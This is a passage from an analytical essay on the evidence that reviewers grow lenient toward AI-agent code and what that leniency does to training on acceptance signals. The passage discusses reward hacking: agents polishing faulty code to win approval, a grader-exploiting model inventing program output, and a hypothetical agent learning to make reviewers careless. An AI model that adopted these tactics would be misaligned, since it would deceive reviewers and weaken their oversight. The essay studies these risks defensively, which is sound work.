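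The tests that came with the changes would not have revealed much of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed on it too, so they would have passed even if the change had done nothing.

The researchers chose changes that were easy to run in isolation, which favors small ones whose gains vanish easily, so they warn that 9 in 30 may overstate the failure rate among merged performance changes in general. The figure is also an estimate of the faulty share of accepted code, not of a0.

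### METR's blinded review

Most of the merge decisions discussed so far came from people who knew an agent had written the code and may have spent little time reviewing it. The METR trial described earlier came closer to a careful review. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, took the problems from SWE-bench Verified and published the trial in March 2026.

Two of the four maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all well-known Python projects. The 296 agent patches (proposed changes) covered 95 problems and came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in the 47 human-written patches without telling the maintainers which patches were written by humans. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

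The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub in private copies of the projects. They didn't have the usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the agents to meet. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

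METR counted nearly every patch that failed the tests as a rejection without asking for a review. On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. But the maintainers had accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

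The adjustment uses 68% as the true acceptance rate, a1. If every human patch was good enough to merge, 68% estimates how often these maintainers accept a good patch. But dividing by a1 gives the share of good agent patches only if the maintainers never accept a bad one. Suppose they accepted 34% of a model's patches and their false acceptance rate was 20%. The adjustment would put the share of good patches at 34 / 68, or 50%, when it was actually (34 − 20) / (68 − 20), or about 29%. METR didn't measure the false acceptance rate, so its adjusted scores may be too high.

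The 68% figure is uncertain because, with only 47 patches, sampling error alone is about 13 points in either direction. It also doesn't mean that a third of the merged human code was bad. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. Many of the refusals were therefore over finishing touches. The projects' standards may also have changed since the original merges. And because METR had selected patches that had already passed one review, some had probably passed by luck.

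The figure does show how much one decision can depend on who makes it and when. If a good patch has a 68% chance of acceptance, a reward based on one review will mark it as a failure about one time in three. Random errors of this kind slow training, but they average out over many decisions, as they do in the Cursor Tab example. More data of the same kind won't remove errors that consistently favor a certain kind of faulty code.

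The maintainers were stricter than the tests, and they rarely accepted patches that had failed. METR had them look at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and they found a patch worth merging for only one problem. Even when METR counted any patch at least 80% of the way to being ready, the agents' scores were about half their test scores.

METR found weak evidence that the gap between test pass rates and maintainers' merge rates was widening by 9.6 points a year. The trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so neither the scores nor the trend describes current agents.

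The 68% baseline may not last either. METR cautions that maintainers' standards "may shift substantially", in which case it would have to remeasure the baseline before using it to adjust later results.

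## Are reviewers becoming more lenient toward agent-written code?

Showing that code reviewers have become more lenient (that a0 has risen) would require following the same people over time and knowing which changes were faulty. None of the studies in this section did both. The longest followed 400 reviewers for months but did not establish which changes were faulty, and the experiments with known faults tested each person in a single sitting. There is fairly good evidence that regular reviewers came to approve agent code more often and comment on it less. The evidence that people miss more faults as they get used to approving comes from a different task, approving single commands for an agent to run.

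### Four hundred repeat reviewers

Yu and colleagues started from 16,895 human reviews in AIDev and kept the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Those people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, with a median of 17 each. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and compared the early half with the late half. Comparing people with themselves matters because an overall approval rate can rise just because strict reviewers leave and lenient ones arrive. The researchers also pooled all the reviews and divided them into deciles by how many agent reviews the person had already done.

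| Measure | Start | End | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late halves |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last deciles |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last deciles |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last deciles |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last deciles |
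| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late halves |

About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The rise in approval between the halves is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001).

The approval rate here is the share of reviews, not pull requests, that are approvals. One pull request can collect several reviews, so the rate depends on how many rounds a change goes through. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of 50%, although both approved the change. About 60% of the early reviews were only comments, and most of the rise in the approval rate seems to come from reviewers commenting fewer times before they approve. When the published deciles are averaged into halves, comment-only reviews fell by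 about 5 points and change requests by about 2. Fewer rounds could mean that the agent's first attempt was better, or that the reviewer raised fewer objections to it.

The sample also leaves out people who tried reviewing agent code and gave up. Those who went on to review ten or more pull requests probably had a better experience with agents than most, so the trend may not hold for reviewers in general.

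### Why the rise is 7 points in one count and 14 in another

The 14.5-point rise across the deciles is larger than the 6.7-point rise between the halves mostly because it compares groups that are further apart. If approval climbs steadily through ten groups, the last group is nine steps above the first, while the average of the last five is five steps above the average of the first five. A gap of 6.7 points between halves therefore implies a gap of about 12 points between the first and last deciles.

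Heavy reviewers could also have inflated the decile figure. Of the 400 people, 52 wrote at least 50 reviews each. Yu and colleagues numbered each person's reviews from first to last and sorted the pool by those numbers, but they don't say whether they first divided each number by the person's total. If they didn't, somebody with 17 reviews could never appear in the last deciles, which would consist almost entirely of heavy reviewers' work. If light reviewers always approved 28% of the time and heavy reviewers 42%, approval would then climb across the deciles even though no reviewer had become more lenient.

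The published figures allow a rough check of whether the researchers scaled the numbers. If they did, the first five deciles contain roughly the early half of everyone's reviews, and their average should be close to the early approval rate. The first five deciles average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the reported rates of 30.1% and 36.8% for the early and late halves. Unscaled numbers would be unlikely to match so well, so heavy reviewers probably didn't create the trend. The comparison of halves is still safer to quote, because the statistical test applies only to that comparison and the result barely changes when every reviewer counts equally (30.5% to 36.6%).

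The paper's text is slightly inconsistent with its table. The text describes the fall in change requests, from 11.2% to 5.6%, as a difference between the first and second halves, but the table lists those rates for the first and last deciles. Averaging the deciles within each half gives a smaller fall, from 8.9% to 6.7%.

### Better code, justified trust or weaker checking?

Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the agents they compared all received updates during 2025, so any of the three explanations for rising approvals could apply. The researchers tried to narrow them down by looking at what else might have changed.

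The human baseline is 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, 30.7% of reviews of agent code were approvals, compared with 37.8% for human code. By June, agent code was about 10 points ahead, and the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%. That fall is good evidence against general leniency, which should have raised approvals of human code too. But the data can't separate leniency toward agents from better agent code, because both would produce the same pattern. Too few people had enough reviews in both periods for a person-by-person test, so the comparison is between whole groups in each month. Nobody has explained why approvals of human code fell.

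Agent pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't just getting shorter changes. But changes of the same length can be easier or harder to check.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, the researchers fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the date and the number of agent reviews the person had done. They could not do this for the other 57, because 52 never approved anything and five always did. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly did. If agents had improved steadily for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects are hard to separate.

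The results for individual agents are consistent with the code having improved. Among Copilot's 241 repeat reviewers, approval rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The rises for Devin (3.8 points) and Codex (1.8) and the fall for Cursor (1.4) could all be due to chance. An improvement in Copilot alone could therefore account for much of the overall result. Yu and colleagues reply that people who had reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. That would suggest a change in the reviewers, but it is based on 75 reviewer-agent pairs, almost none of which allowed a direct comparison within one person.

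The researchers consider three explanations for the trend. Reviewers may have learned from experience that an agent's work is usually sound. Their backlog may have grown, so that they took longer to reach each pull request but still approved it. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation because reviewers commented less as they approved more. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that if justified trust were the only cause, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as carefully.

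Fewer comments do not necessarily mean less inspection, however, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Suppose a correct change draws 0.6 comments on average and a faulty one draws 1.6. If the share of correct changes rises from 60% to 80%, comments per review fall from 1.0 to 0.8. That is about the size of the fall in the data, yet the reviewers in this example have not changed their behavior. Part of the link between comments and approvals may also be an artifact of the measure, because an approval usually needs less explanation than a review that asks for something. Even if reviewers do inspect less, their trust may be justified, since checking takes time and a sensible reviewer spends less of it on an author whose work has been reliable.

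The longer wait for a review fits the backlog explanation, but the wait is measured from when the pull request opens. It therefore mostly reflects time in the queue, and we can't tell from it how long anyone spent reading the change. Yu and colleagues also found no clear relationship between longer waits and approval.

Habituation is therefore plausible, but the study doesn't show that it happened, because the record would look much the same if reviewers had correctly learned that agents were improving. The precautions the researchers recommend, such as rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, make sense under any of the three interpretations.

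### A planted dangerous command

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. The correct response was to refuse it, but only 143 testers (13.6%) did.

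The false acceptance rate rose from about 83% early in a session to about 95% after 50 or more prompts. The increase can't be due to better code, because the planted command was always dangerous.

The decline may still overstate how much any one person changed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command or how many testers were in each group. If people who click quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than time spent on the task. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being watched, and these testers approved the command anyway.

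In Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most commands are routine, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the 97% alone isn't evidence of carelessness. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Answering a permission prompt is a much smaller decision than reviewing code. The prompt interrupts other work, and the user has to decide whether one command is safe to run now. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. A pull request is finished work with a description and test results, and the reviewer has to decide whether it does what it should. Reviewers can take their time and ask for changes. People should get used to prompts much faster than to pull requests, and the rejection rate for plans suggests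 that they don't approve everything. The experiment is probably a better guide to edits that people accept with one keypress, like the suggestions that Cursor trains Tab on, than to merges.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and the case for that product is stronger if people are bad at reading prompts. That interest doesn't justify dismissing a refusal rate as low as 13.6%, but a replication by someone without a product to launch would be useful.

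### Redundant code and milder comments

Reviewers may also overlook faults that cause no immediate trouble. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that repeat something the project already contains. Duplicated code can work and pass every test, but it causes trouble later when a developer fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

The researchers examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in AIDev. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then measured how similar each new function was to the existing ones. They excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed. Each pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, so one function that closely duplicated existing code was enough to raise it. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287,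 and humans' averaged 0.153.

They then ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Most comments were neutral for both agent and human code. Comments on agent code were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human code, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that agent code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant while duplication builds up.

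The study doesn't establish that conclusion, because the researchers didn't check whether the pull requests with the most duplication were the ones that got mild comments, or whether reviewers merged them. A mild tone is also a poor measure of scrutiny, since few people get angry with a program and a reviewer can politely list ten faults. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. The researchers removed comments by bots, but a filter for bot accounts could miss AI-written reviews like those posted from a maintainer's account in crewAI.

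Even if the conclusion is right, the study compares agents with humans rather than earlier reviews with later ones. Duplication is a good candidate for the kind of fault that reviewers let through, but the study can't show whether they let more of it through over time.

### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

If reviewers were more lenient simply because they believed an AI had written the code, changing the label should change their decisions. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 developers in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each developer reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a revision proposed in response to a review comment. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI. They also knew which revisions were correct, so they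 could observe false acceptances directly.

The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the label did not clearly change this pattern. So if agents submit more complex changes, a0 can rise because reviewers miss more faults, even if they trust the agents no more than before.

The result is evidence against the idea that the label "written by AI" is enough to make reviewers lenient or strict. But the study could have missed a real effect, and a single session can't measure how months of agreeable pull requests affect reviewers.

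*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reached a similar result with a different design. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was an entry-level or a principal engineer, and whether that person had used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the use of AI did not. Reviewers seem to judge code partly by its author's standing, so an agent with a good reputation might benefit in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

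People may also spend more time on AI code without checking it any better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code with or without a label saying a language model had written it. They spent longer on the labeled code but did not examine it more thoroughly. Review time is therefore a weak measure of scrutiny, even when it excludes time spent waiting in a queue.

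### What reviewers say and what they do

When asked directly, most reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human and AI code. About half of the practitioners had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
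| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI code less at first, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports that people were still willing to review AI code if it was limited in scope, somebody had tested it beyond the automated checks, and a person would take responsibility for it after the merge.

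The answers also suggest another reason comments might fall. When respondents ranked how they spend their time on a review, running the code ranked higher for AI pull requests and writing feedback ranked lower. A reviewer who runs the code and finds that it works may leave no comments. Repository records would then show less activity even though the reviewer had checked more.

The answers showed little sign of habituation. People who had reviewed more AI pull requests showed a slightly smaller gap in trust between human and AI code, but the relationship was weak (correlation −0.13) and disappeared when the researchers compared groups by experience. People may not relax much with practice, or they may not notice themselves doing it.

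A much larger survey suggests that many reviewers fall short of their own standards. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They asked respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding what had changed. Each question about change went to a random subset of roughly 240 to 320 people.

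| Change since AI-assisted coding | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Another described losing the patience to read line by line. These accounts rely on memories of how things used to be. They come from the 9% of people who answered the invitation, and they concern AI-assisted code in general, including code that a colleague wrote with an AI's help. But several answers support the same conclusion. If changes are larger and more often subtly wrong, and reviewers are tired and hurried, more faults will probably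 get through. The growth in large pull requests is also consistent with the experiment by Singh and colleagues, assuming that larger changes tend to be more complex.

Some answers to the survey were more encouraging. About 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted toward design and intent. In a separate branch of the survey, 78% said using AI to help them review had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had lowered it. A reviewer who leaves small errors to a tool may read fewer lines and still catch as many faults. Newman and colleagues didn't count faults, so we can't tell from their survey how often this works.

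These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Reviewers can believe that AI code requires more evidence but lack the time to look for it. They can also start out much stricter with agents than with people, relax over the following months, and still be stricter with agents. Yu and colleagues found that by June 2025 reviewers were approving agent code more readily than human code, which is harder to reconcile with the first survey. Either the agent changes were better or easier to approve, or reviewers were less strict in practice than they say they are.

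Developers' posts on Reddit and Hacker News show how unwelcome reviewing AI-written code can be. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, quote a reviewer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". This resentment could make reviewers reject more code, or just want to get the review over with. People with complaints are more likely to post on forums, so the posts are a poor guide to how common either response is.

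Across projects as a whole, agent code has been getting more review. The fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found coincided with a rise in the median time to merge an agent pull request, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. The median for human code also rose, from about five hours to eight, so busier reviewers may explain some of the delay. Projects also seem to choose where to skip review. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

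Agarwal and colleagues see this trend as the opposite of habituation, but both could be real. This trend concerns whether anybody reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how regular reviewers responded to the changes they reviewed. Most of the increase in review also came after July 2025, when the data on the 400 reviewers end.

Suppose a project at first merges half of its agent pull requests without review, and its reviewers accept 20% of the faulty changes they see, so 60% of all faulty changes get in. Later the project merges only 14% of agent pull requests without review, but its reviewers now accept 35% of the faulty changes they see. Only 44% of all faulty changes now get in, even though every reviewer has become more lenient. An agent trained on merges would be rewarded for faulty code less often than before, while an agent trained on the reviewers' decisions would be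 rewarded for it more often.

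## When does leniency change what the agent learns?

Leniency (a rise in a0) always changes what an acceptance rate means, but it changes what an agent learns only in some cases. If reviewers' mistakes are random, an agent trained on their decisions still moves toward correct code, but more slowly. It learns something different if it can win approval in other ways, such as making faulty code look tidy, and leniency makes those ways more rewarding than getting the code right. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens, using illustrative percentages rather than measured ones.

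### One acceptance rate, two explanations

With g again the share of correct changes, the acceptance rate is:

A = g · a1 + (1 − g) · a0

In the original example, with g at 60%, a1 at 90% and a0 at 20%, A is 62%. Suppose the reviewer becomes more lenient and a0 rises to 50%. A rises to 74% (0.54 + 0.20), although the agent writes the same code. The share of accepted changes that are correct falls from 87% to 73%.

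A better agent could produce the same rate. If 77% of its changes are correct and a0 is still 20%, A is also 74%. But 94% of the accepted changes are then correct, and reviewers accept only about a quarter as many faulty ones.

| | g | a1 | a0 | A | Correct share of accepted changes | a1 − a0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 87% | 0.7 |
| More lenient reviewer | 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% | 73% | 0.4 |
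| Better agent | 77% | 90% | 20% | 74% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Both rates up 10 points | 60% | 100% | 30% | 72% | 83% | 0.7 |

### The reward for being correct

The same formula can be written as A = a0 + g(a1 − a0). The gap a1 − a0 is the average number of acceptances the agent gains by replacing a faulty change with a correct one. It is 0.7 under the strict reviewer and 0.4 under the lenient one.

Training usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, so that each update depends on whether a change did better or worse than usual. With the strict reviewer, a correct change scores 0.90 − 0.62 = +0.28 on average and a faulty one scores 0.20 − 0.62 = −0.42. With the lenient reviewer, the scores shrink to +0.16 and −0.24. If the strict reviewer's a1 and a0 both rise by 10 points, the baseline does too, and the scores stay at +0.28 and −0.42. Becoming equally more lenient toward correct and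 faulty changes therefore doesn't weaken the training signal.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the same result in general form in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. They note that it is exact only if training subtracts the average reward and does nothing else. GRPO, a widely used training method, also divides by the spread of the rewards, so under GRPO the rise in a0 to 50% weakens the signal by about 37% instead of 43%.

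The gap can also shrink for good reasons. In the earlier example of justified trust, it falls to 0.64, so the agent gains slightly less from each further improvement.

### When leniency only slows learning

A gap of 0.4 still favors correct code, so why would the agent learn anything else? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that it often wouldn't. They study an agent whose answers are either good or bad and a grader that makes random mistakes. If p is the share of bad answers, training with GRPO changes it at the rate:

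dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here J is the gap a1 − a0, η is the size of the training steps, and σ is the spread of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, training makes no progress, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. By the paper's rule of thumb, halving J doubles the number of steps needed, so if J fell from 0.7 to 0.4, training would take about 1.75 times as long.

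They tested this by training a small model on Python problems and randomly flipping some of the test results. One setting matched the strict reviewer, with a0 at 20% and a1 at 90%. In that setting, the model went from solving about 13% of the test problems to 18.6%, compared with 20.8% when the grader made no mistakes. With a0 at 70% and a1 at 100%, it reached 14.6%. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the results can't show whether the slower ones would have caught up.

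A delay can become a permanent loss if a company's budget runs out and it stops training. Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, to keep training stable. Rad and colleagues show that training then stops where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A smaller gap weakens the reward's pull, so training stops earlier and leaves more faulty answers.

### Checking or polishing

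The argument that leniency only slows learning depends on mistakes being random, with a reviewer equally likely to miss any fault. Real reviewers miss some faults more often than others, and an agent can learn which ones.

Suppose the agent has time for one extra step before it submits a change. It can either check its work, which raises the share of correct changes by 10 points, or add tidy formatting and a confident description, which fixes nothing but raises a0 by 15 points.

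| | Strict reviewer (a0 = 20%) | Lenient reviewer (a0 = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking: 0.1 × (a1 − a0) | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Polishing: 0.4 × 0.15 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

An agent with the same abilities earns more by checking its work under the strict reviewer and by polishing it under the lenient one. The two options are equal when a0 is 30%, where each adds 0.06. Above that, the reward favors spending effort on appearance, and a better training algorithm would only make the agent learn this sooner.

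Polishing also makes checking less attractive. Once it raises the lenient reviewer's a0 from 50% to 65%, the gap is 0.25, and checking would add only 0.025. Better code, in turn, makes polishing less attractive. If 80% of the agent's changes are correct, polishing adds 0.03 instead of 0.06 because there are fewer faulty changes to disguise.

However, this result depends on how polish works. The example assumes that polish adds 15 points to a0 under either reviewer. If a fixed share of the faulty changes that a reviewer would have rejected gets accepted because of polish, then polish adds less under the lenient reviewer, who rejects fewer of them. A polish that adds 15 points under the strict reviewer would then add about 9 under the lenient one, for a gain of 0.0375, and checking would still be slightly ahead. Leniency always lowers the reward for checking, but whether polishing overtakes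 checking depends on the reviewers, and an agent with enough time can do both.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show why it matters what other traits come with polish. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the model began to invent program output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. For common phrases, the difference between a stall and a collapse depended largely on whether answers containing the phrase had tended to be better or worse than average. By the same logic, rewarding readable names might only stall a coding agent, while rewarding code that hides its own errors could make it worse.

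### What happens to the 25% threshold

Cursor's simplified reward for Tab makes a suggestion worth showing if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose a suggestion has a 5% chance of being correct. With the strict reviewer's rates, users accept it 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23.5% of the time, so the model should not show it. If a0, the acceptance rate for incorrect suggestions, rises to 50%, users accept it 52% of the time and the model should show it.

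The threshold fails long before that point. Once a0 passes 25%, even a suggestion that is certain to be wrong earns more on average than silence. An equal rise in both rates can also cause this failure, though it was harmless when the agent was choosing between edits. With a1 at 100% and a0 at 30%, every suggestion earns more on average than silence, because silence still earns 0.

With the strict reviewer, the threshold blocks suggestions with less than about a 7% chance of being correct. To block the same suggestions when a0 is 50%, the company would have to measure a0 and raise the threshold to about 53%. But a suggestion with a 5% chance of being correct is often obviously wrong, and users would reject it more often than this arithmetic assumes, so the problem is mostly with suggestions that look plausible.

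### Why later versions look better

Label drift causes a different problem when a company pools decisions from different months. Suppose reviewers judge version 1 in January, when they accept 20% of incorrect changes (a0), and version 2 in June, when they accept 50%. If 60% of each version's changes are correct, version 1 has an acceptance rate of 62% and version 2 has one of 74%. Version 2 would match version 1's 62% even if only 30% of its changes were correct.

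A model trained on the pooled data to predict acceptance will attribute acceptance to whatever distinguishes version 2. If version 2 happens to write longer comments, long comments will seem to cause acceptance. A company that uses this model as a reward will train its next agent to write longer comments. Cursor's five-hour cycle largely avoids the problem, since reviewers can't change much in five hours and each batch has its own baseline. The problem is greater for critics trained on a long record of past decisions.

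*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) had people score an agent's behavior in real time and compared their scores only within windows of about five seconds, assuming that standards don't change that fast. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) uses the date of each judgment to estimate people's latest preferences. This makes sense if tastes have changed, but if reviewers have become careless, it fits the agent to their most careless judgments.

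An A/B test removes the calendar error because a0 is the same for both versions. Their acceptance rates then differ by the difference in g multiplied by the gap. But leniency still shrinks the gap. Suppose 60% of the first version's changes are correct and 70% of the second's. Strict reviewers accept 62% and 69%, while lenient ones accept 74% and 78%. The second version still scores higher, but the company needs about two and a half times as many decisions to be equally sure that it is better. The worse version can also score higher. If the first version polishes its faulty changes, lenient reviewers accept 80% of its work, compared with 78% of the second version's.

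If decisions about both versions in an A/B test feed the same training run, each version also learns from the other's users, which *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows can distort the comparison. A short test can also miss slow changes in users. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which the effect of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between two months and one year. If a version of an agent gradually makes its own reviewers careless, a test lasting a few days won't detect it.

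### When approvals make reviewers more lenient

In the cases so far, a0 rises for reasons unrelated to the agent. But reviewers may also relax because they keep approving the agent's work. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same link between experience and approval as Yu and colleagues, but neither study could establish whether a0 had risen, so the loop described next is hypothetical.

Suppose each approval makes a reviewer slightly more lenient, and each accepted fault that is later discovered makes them stricter by ten times as much. The reviewer's a0 then settles where approvals are ten times as common as discovered faults. Out of 100 changes, of which 60 are correct, the reviewer approves 54 correct ones and 40·a0 faulty ones. If every accepted fault is discovered, a0 settles where 54 + 40·a0 = 400·a0, so a0 = 15%. If fewer are discovered, a0 settles higher.

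| Accepted faults that come to light | Where a0 settles when g = 60% | Gap a1 − a0 | Value of g at which the gap reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 0.75 | 90% |
| Half | 34% | 0.56 | 80% |
| A quarter | 90% | 0 | 60% |

If half the faults stay hidden, a0 settles just above 30%, the point at which polishing begins to earn more reward than checking. If three quarters stay hidden, the reviewer accepts good and bad code equally often, so the agent learns nothing about correctness from acceptance.

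The last column shows that as the agent's code improves, fewer faults turn up after the merge, so the reviewer grows more lenient. This continues until the gap closes and the agent has nothing more to gain from being correct. How good the agent can become depends on how many faults people eventually find, so the limit is lower if polish also makes faults harder to find after the merge.

Real reviewers won't follow a ten-to-one rule, and some would never relax completely. But the loop only requires reviewers to adjust their effort to how often their mistakes are exposed, so it can occur even if the agent doesn't deceive anyone.

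### Does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. Their standard example is a bank that predicts a borrower will default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. In each round, the bank fits the best model to the data that its previous model helped to create:

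θ(next) = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from D(θ(now))

D(θ) is the data that result from using the model with parameters θ. That model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives the same model.

Retraining reaches such a point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data change too much, retraining can alternate between models forever. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so each new model is wrong about the data it produces.

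A stable model isn't necessarily good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a stable model is close to the best available, where "best" means having the lowest loss on the labels. If the labels are merges, an agent could be stable and close to optimal by this measure while its reviewers approve nearly everything.

Their theory also assumes that people have no memory, so using the same model twice produces the same data both times. Reviewers who get used to an agent don't behave like that. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the previous state of the population as well as the current model. In a simple case, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × (the model's prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the next outcome becomes 1 + 2ε × (the last outcome),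 and any difference between rounds is multiplied by 2ε each time. The process settles only if ε is below one half, whereas the condition without memory requires only that ε be below 1.

Brown and colleagues analyze a cautious strategy of keeping the same model in use until people's responses stop changing before retraining it. A company that releases a new version every five hours does the opposite. Brown and colleagues also prove that waiting isn't necessary if the response is weak enough, but nobody has measured how strongly code reviewers respond. Reviewers' workloads and deadlines change too, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to responses that also shift over time.

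*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose an outcome depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction, with strength c. Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from its stable value by c/(1 + d), where d is a penalty that keeps predictions small. If c is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the distance halves each round. If c is 1.5, the distance grows by half each round without a penalty, but shrinks by 25% with a penalty of 1. If the distance keeps shrinking, the model ends up ranking things by the part of the outcome it can't influence, even if that part is weak.

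This would be reassuring for a coding agent if the fixed part of reviewers' decisions were correctness, but it could equally be a lasting preference for tidy code. These results also concern models that predict outcomes, under mathematical conditions that large neural networks generally don't satisfy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) looks at a closer case, in which developers repeatedly retrain a model of human preferences and then optimize against it, and concludes that the usual guarantee of fast convergence doesn't apply.

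### Could an agent learn to make reviewers careless?

If an agent earned more reward from careless reviewers, training could favor behavior that causes carelessness as well as behavior that exploits it. For example, the agent might submit a long run of small, easy changes before a difficult one.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). It can change who the users are, for example when strict reviewers stop using an agent and lenient ones stay. It can also change how the same users respond to the same thing, as with reviewer drift.

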